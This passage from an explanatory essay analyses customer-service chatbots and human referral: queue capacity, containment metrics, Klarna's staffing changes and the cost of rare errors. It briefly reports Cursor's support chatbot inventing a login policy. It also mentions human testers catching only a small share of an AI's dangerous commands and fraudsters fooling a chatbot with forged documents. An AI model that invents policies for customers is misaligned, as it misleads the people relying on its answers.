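Dignity is hard to include in a cost-benefit calculation. Someone asking about a bereavement fare may want to talk to a person even if the chatbot would give the same answer. A customer whom the retailer suspects of fraud can reasonably want to explain herself to a person who will take responsibility for the decision. The retailer could always offer a person in such cases, regardless of the calculation. It should do the same when someone may be in danger.

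The rule also treats each case separately. A worker who gets the returns policy wrong misinforms the few customers she serves that day, while a chatbot with the same error may misinform everyone who asks. The retailer should estimate the total damage a fault could do before anyone notices it, as well as the average cost of one mistake.

### When more cases arrive than staff can take

Twenty-four agents who each need 12 minutes per case can clear 120 cases an hour, or two a minute. They can keep up if the chatbot normally refers 100 cases an hour. If a fault raises referrals to 300 an hour, or five a minute, the queue grows by three cases a minute, and 30 customers are waiting after ten minutes. The agents need 15 minutes to clear those 30, so anyone who joins the queue behind them waits longer than the 15-minute target in California's AB 1609.

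After an hour, 180 customers are waiting and a new arrival faces a 90-minute wait. If an engineer fixes the fault then, the staff can clear only 20 more cases an hour than they receive, so the queue takes another nine hours to disappear. In practice it would shrink faster because some customers would give up.

Spare capacity would clear the queue much faster. Thirty agents could handle 150 cases an hour, so the same fault would leave 150 people waiting after an hour, and the queue would disappear in three hours instead of nine. The six extra agents would cost $180 an hour. They would have less to do on a normal day unless the retailer gave them other work they could interrupt.

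Spare capacity also helps on ordinary days, because customers don't arrive at even intervals. Call centres often plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula, which allows for random arrivals and cases of varying length. For 24 agents and 100 referrals an hour, it gives an average wait of just under a minute. At 115 referrals, still within the agents' capacity, the average wait rises to about nine minutes.

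Automation can use up this spare capacity, because the chatbot handles the easy cases and leaves the slow ones to agents. If the average case takes 18 minutes instead of 12, the same 24 agents can clear only 80 an hour. In its April letter opposing an early draft of AB 1609, CalChamber described a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer and wants to transfer a pension. Staff have to confirm the death, the caller's identity and the caller's legal authority, and CalChamber warned that hurrying them increases the risk of fraud, which means that time pressure raises *q* in the rule.

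Callbacks move work to a quieter time but don't reduce it. They suit the customer with the kettle, who can get on with her day, as long as the retailer offers only times when staff will be free. After the one-hour fault, the 24 agents can take 20 extra calls an hour, so the last of the 180 customers should get an appointment about nine hours later rather than a promise that someone will call soon.

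The retailer should serve urgent cases first. If 30 of the 300 hourly referrals concern stolen accounts or possible danger, the agents can take all 30 with little delay, but they can then serve only 90 of the other 270 customers. Some customers will learn which words move them up the queue, so the retailer should check its own records for signs of a stolen account. It should still treat any sign of danger as real.

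If most of the extra referrals come from a single fault, the retailer can often settle them together. For example, if a fault has made the chatbot refuse every refund since 9 a.m., a worker can list the affected orders, reverse the refusals in one batch and write to the customers, who then no longer need to queue.

### Measures that reward giving up

Companies often judge a chatbot by containment or deflection, the share of chats that don't reach staff. Containment rises when the chatbot solves more problems, but it also rises when customers give up. For example, a retailer could raise containment by moving the button for reaching a person to a page that few customers find.

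| Result | Button easy to find | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 600 | 600 |
| Worker solves the problem | 300 | 150 |
| Customer gives up | 100 | 250 |
| Containment | 70% | 85% |
| Problems solved | 90% | 75% |

The retailer saves $900 in staff time, or $6 for each of the 150 additional customers who get no help. A manager with a containment target would report this as a success. Mitchell (2026) argues in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* that service teams often put too much weight on containment and deflection, and that customers suffer when raising those numbers becomes the strategy.

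The way a shop pays for its chatbot can create a similar incentive. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This protects shops from paying for the chatbot's failures but gives Zendesk a reason to keep chats away from staff. A shop should check whether its contract counts abandoned chats as finished by the chatbot.

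Better measures follow the customer's problem to its end, though each can mislead if the retailer uses it alone.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of customers who don't return about the same problem within seven days, by any channel | Some have given up or moved to another shop |
| Time from the first message to a final answer, including the queue | A quick wrong refusal looks good |
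| Share of decisions that are correct in a random sample, with wrong refusals and wrong payments counted separately | The checker may share the chatbot's mistake |
| Share of customers asking for a person who reach one | The person may lack the authority to help |
| Total cost, including errors that customers pay for | The retailer has to estimate customers' losses |

The random sample is probably the best place to start, because it also supplies the *p* that the referral rule needs.

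### Klarna's return to hiring people

Figures from Klarna, a Swedish payments company known for its "buy now, pay later" loans, suggest a smaller change than the usual account describes. Klarna is often cited as a company that replaced people with AI and then changed its mind.

In February 2024 Klarna said the chatbot it built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Fortune (2024) reported that conversations averaged two minutes instead of 11, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that Klarna expected the chatbot to improve that year's profit by $40 million. The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of these figures, because a conversation can be short even if the customer didn't get what they needed.

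In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna began testing a group of remote workers who could log in for shifts, much like Uber drivers. It hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it still used through outside firms. Klarna had therefore never automated all its customer service, and part of the new hiring would bring outsourced work in-house.

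Siemiatkowski disputed headlines about a reversal. According to OODA Loop, he said the chatbot was still handling about 1.3 million requests a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people. That is plausible if each person handled roughly two chats at once, because at 11 minutes per request, the work would otherwise take each of them about 298 hours a month.

Outside assessments were less favourable. According to Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, customers complained that the chatbot gave generic answers and couldn't handle more complicated questions (CX Dive, 2025). She also said Klarna had laid off staff with valuable knowledge of the company. Klarna maintained that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents. Both accounts could be true if the chatbot mostly gets easy questions, because many good ratings for password resets would outweigh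 a few poor ones for disputed debts in the average.

The savings are also hard to judge. Klarna's filing for its stock market listing put them at $39 million in 2024, which The Information considered small for a company that had talked so much about AI. In late 2025 Siemiatkowski said the chatbot had saved $60 million. But CX Dive's figures and the second-quarter results from Klarna (2026) show that the cost of customer service and operations kept rising.

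| Change over one year | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of customer service and operations | +19%, to $50 million | +14%, to $58 million |
| Active customers | +32% | +8% |
| Revenue | +26% | +27% |

A company can save money and still spend more overall if it has more customers to serve. Customer growth could explain Klarna's higher costs in 2025 but not in 2026, when the cost per active customer rose about 5%. Klarna may have spent more on staff, or each customer may have used Klarna more. The cost category also includes operations other than customer service, so outsiders can't tell what the chatbot contributed.

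In February 2026 Siemiatkowski described a two-tier service in which AI handles basic requests and people provide "VIP" service. According to Mitchell, he said everyone who wants a human connection should get one, and that Klarna was recruiting enthusiastic customers to work part-time as agents. He reported that their satisfaction scores were "through the roof" but apparently gave no comparison with other agents, and the recruits may be handling different cases.

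Siemiatkowski also said nobody at Klarna had lost their job, because the company had reduced outsourcing and not replaced people who left. Klarna had earlier said it cut hundreds of jobs as it introduced AI to handle customers' queries, according to the Irish Examiner's *'buy now pay later' firm Klarna says AI chatbots led to layoffs*. Both statements can be true only if "cut" meant leaving vacancies unfilled.

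Klarna isn't returning to its old staffing level. Klarna (2026) reported in February that its whole workforce had shrunk by 49% since late 2022, and Siemiatkowski expects it to fall from over 3,000 people to below 2,000 by 2030. As of 2026, Klarna plans to automate most requests and keep people for customers who want them.

### What customers prefer

Klarna's experience roughly matches the Alibaba experiment, in which AI shortened chats but lowered customers' ratings. Disappointing results also seem to be common outside customer service. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports an IBM survey in which most companies' AI projects did not deliver the expected results.

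Customers are also suspicious of companies' motives. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a survey in which 57% of consumers thought the main reason companies introduce AI assistants is to save money or eliminate jobs. In another survey it quotes, 70% of Americans found dealing with automated phone systems instead of live staff frustrating. Its analysis concludes that "everybody hates" chatbots, which goes further than the evidence. Many phone systems are simple menus, and people who dislike them may still be happy for a chatbot to tell them where their parcel is.

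A retailer can learn more from its own customers' choices than from a general survey. It could offer a random group of customers the choice of a chatbot or a person from the start, show them the real waiting time for a person, and record who chooses which and whether the problem gets solved. The results might show, for example, that most people choose the chatbot for questions about parcels and a person for refused refunds.

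### Letting the chatbot decide more

AI customer support can make mistakes. In April 2025, Cursor's support chatbot invented a login policy. Three months later, as the Senate analysis records, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI customer support "does not make mistakes". But human review becomes a waste once a chatbot makes fewer mistakes than the people who would review it, even if it still makes some.

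Suppose the chatbot improves until it gets only 1% of $40 refunds wrong, while workers still get 2% wrong. (*p* − *q*) × *L* is now negative. If workers decided 1,000 of these refunds a day, the retailer would pay for 200 hours of work, make customers wait, and get ten more errors than if the chatbot decided them. Two workers might also decide the same claim differently because one was tired or in a hurry.

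Referring fewer requests to people can also improve the decisions they still make. A worker who no longer approves routine kettle refunds has more time for a caller who claims to be an executor. She is also less likely to approve requests without reading them, and customers with hard cases reach her sooner.

This argument is convincing for common cases whose outcomes the retailer can check. But a chatbot that is right 99% of the time overall may still get 30% of disputes about late deliveries wrong. Past results are also a poor guide to how it will handle cheats, who look for whatever it gets wrong. The retailer should therefore remove human review from one type of case at a time, keep checking a random sample, and temporarily restore review after each major update.

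### Rare errors that cost a great deal

Now suppose the person claiming to be the executor asks a chatbot to transfer a $300,000 pension. The chatbot wrongly approves one such request in 2,000, and a careful worker wrongly approves one in 5,000. Using the worker instead of the chatbot therefore prevents an average loss of $90 per request (0.0003 × $300,000). If she needs two hours to check the documents, at a cost of $60, the company should still use her.

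The company would also struggle to show that the chatbot is this accurate. If the chatbot makes no errors in *n* test cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 1,000 flawless decisions, it might still be wrong in 0.3% of cases, which would cost an average of $900 per request. The company would need about 6,000 flawless decisions to lower the plausible maximum error rate to one in 2,000, and a new model could make the old results irrelevant.

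A chatbot's rare errors can also happen many at a time. Someone who finds a forged certificate that fools it can use the same method on every account, as the Instagram attackers did. The average matters little to a widow who has lost her pension if the company can't recover the money or refuses to replace it.

People are bad at noticing rare problems, which is the main difficulty with relying on them here. If a worker caught only 13.6% of the chatbot's wrong approvals, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, her work would cost $60 and prevent about $20 in losses on average. To be worth her cost, she needs to examine the documents herself, with enough time and authority to refuse. A waiting period would help even if she missed the fraud.

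The two arguments conflict most when an error does little harm to the company but can badly hurt a customer, as when a chatbot closes an honest customer's account for suspected fraud. The chatbot might make fewer mistakes than staff but still leave that customer with no person to hear her case. The retailer could let the chatbot suspend a suspicious account for a day, which would stop a thief immediately, and require an employee to hear from the customer before closing the account permanently.
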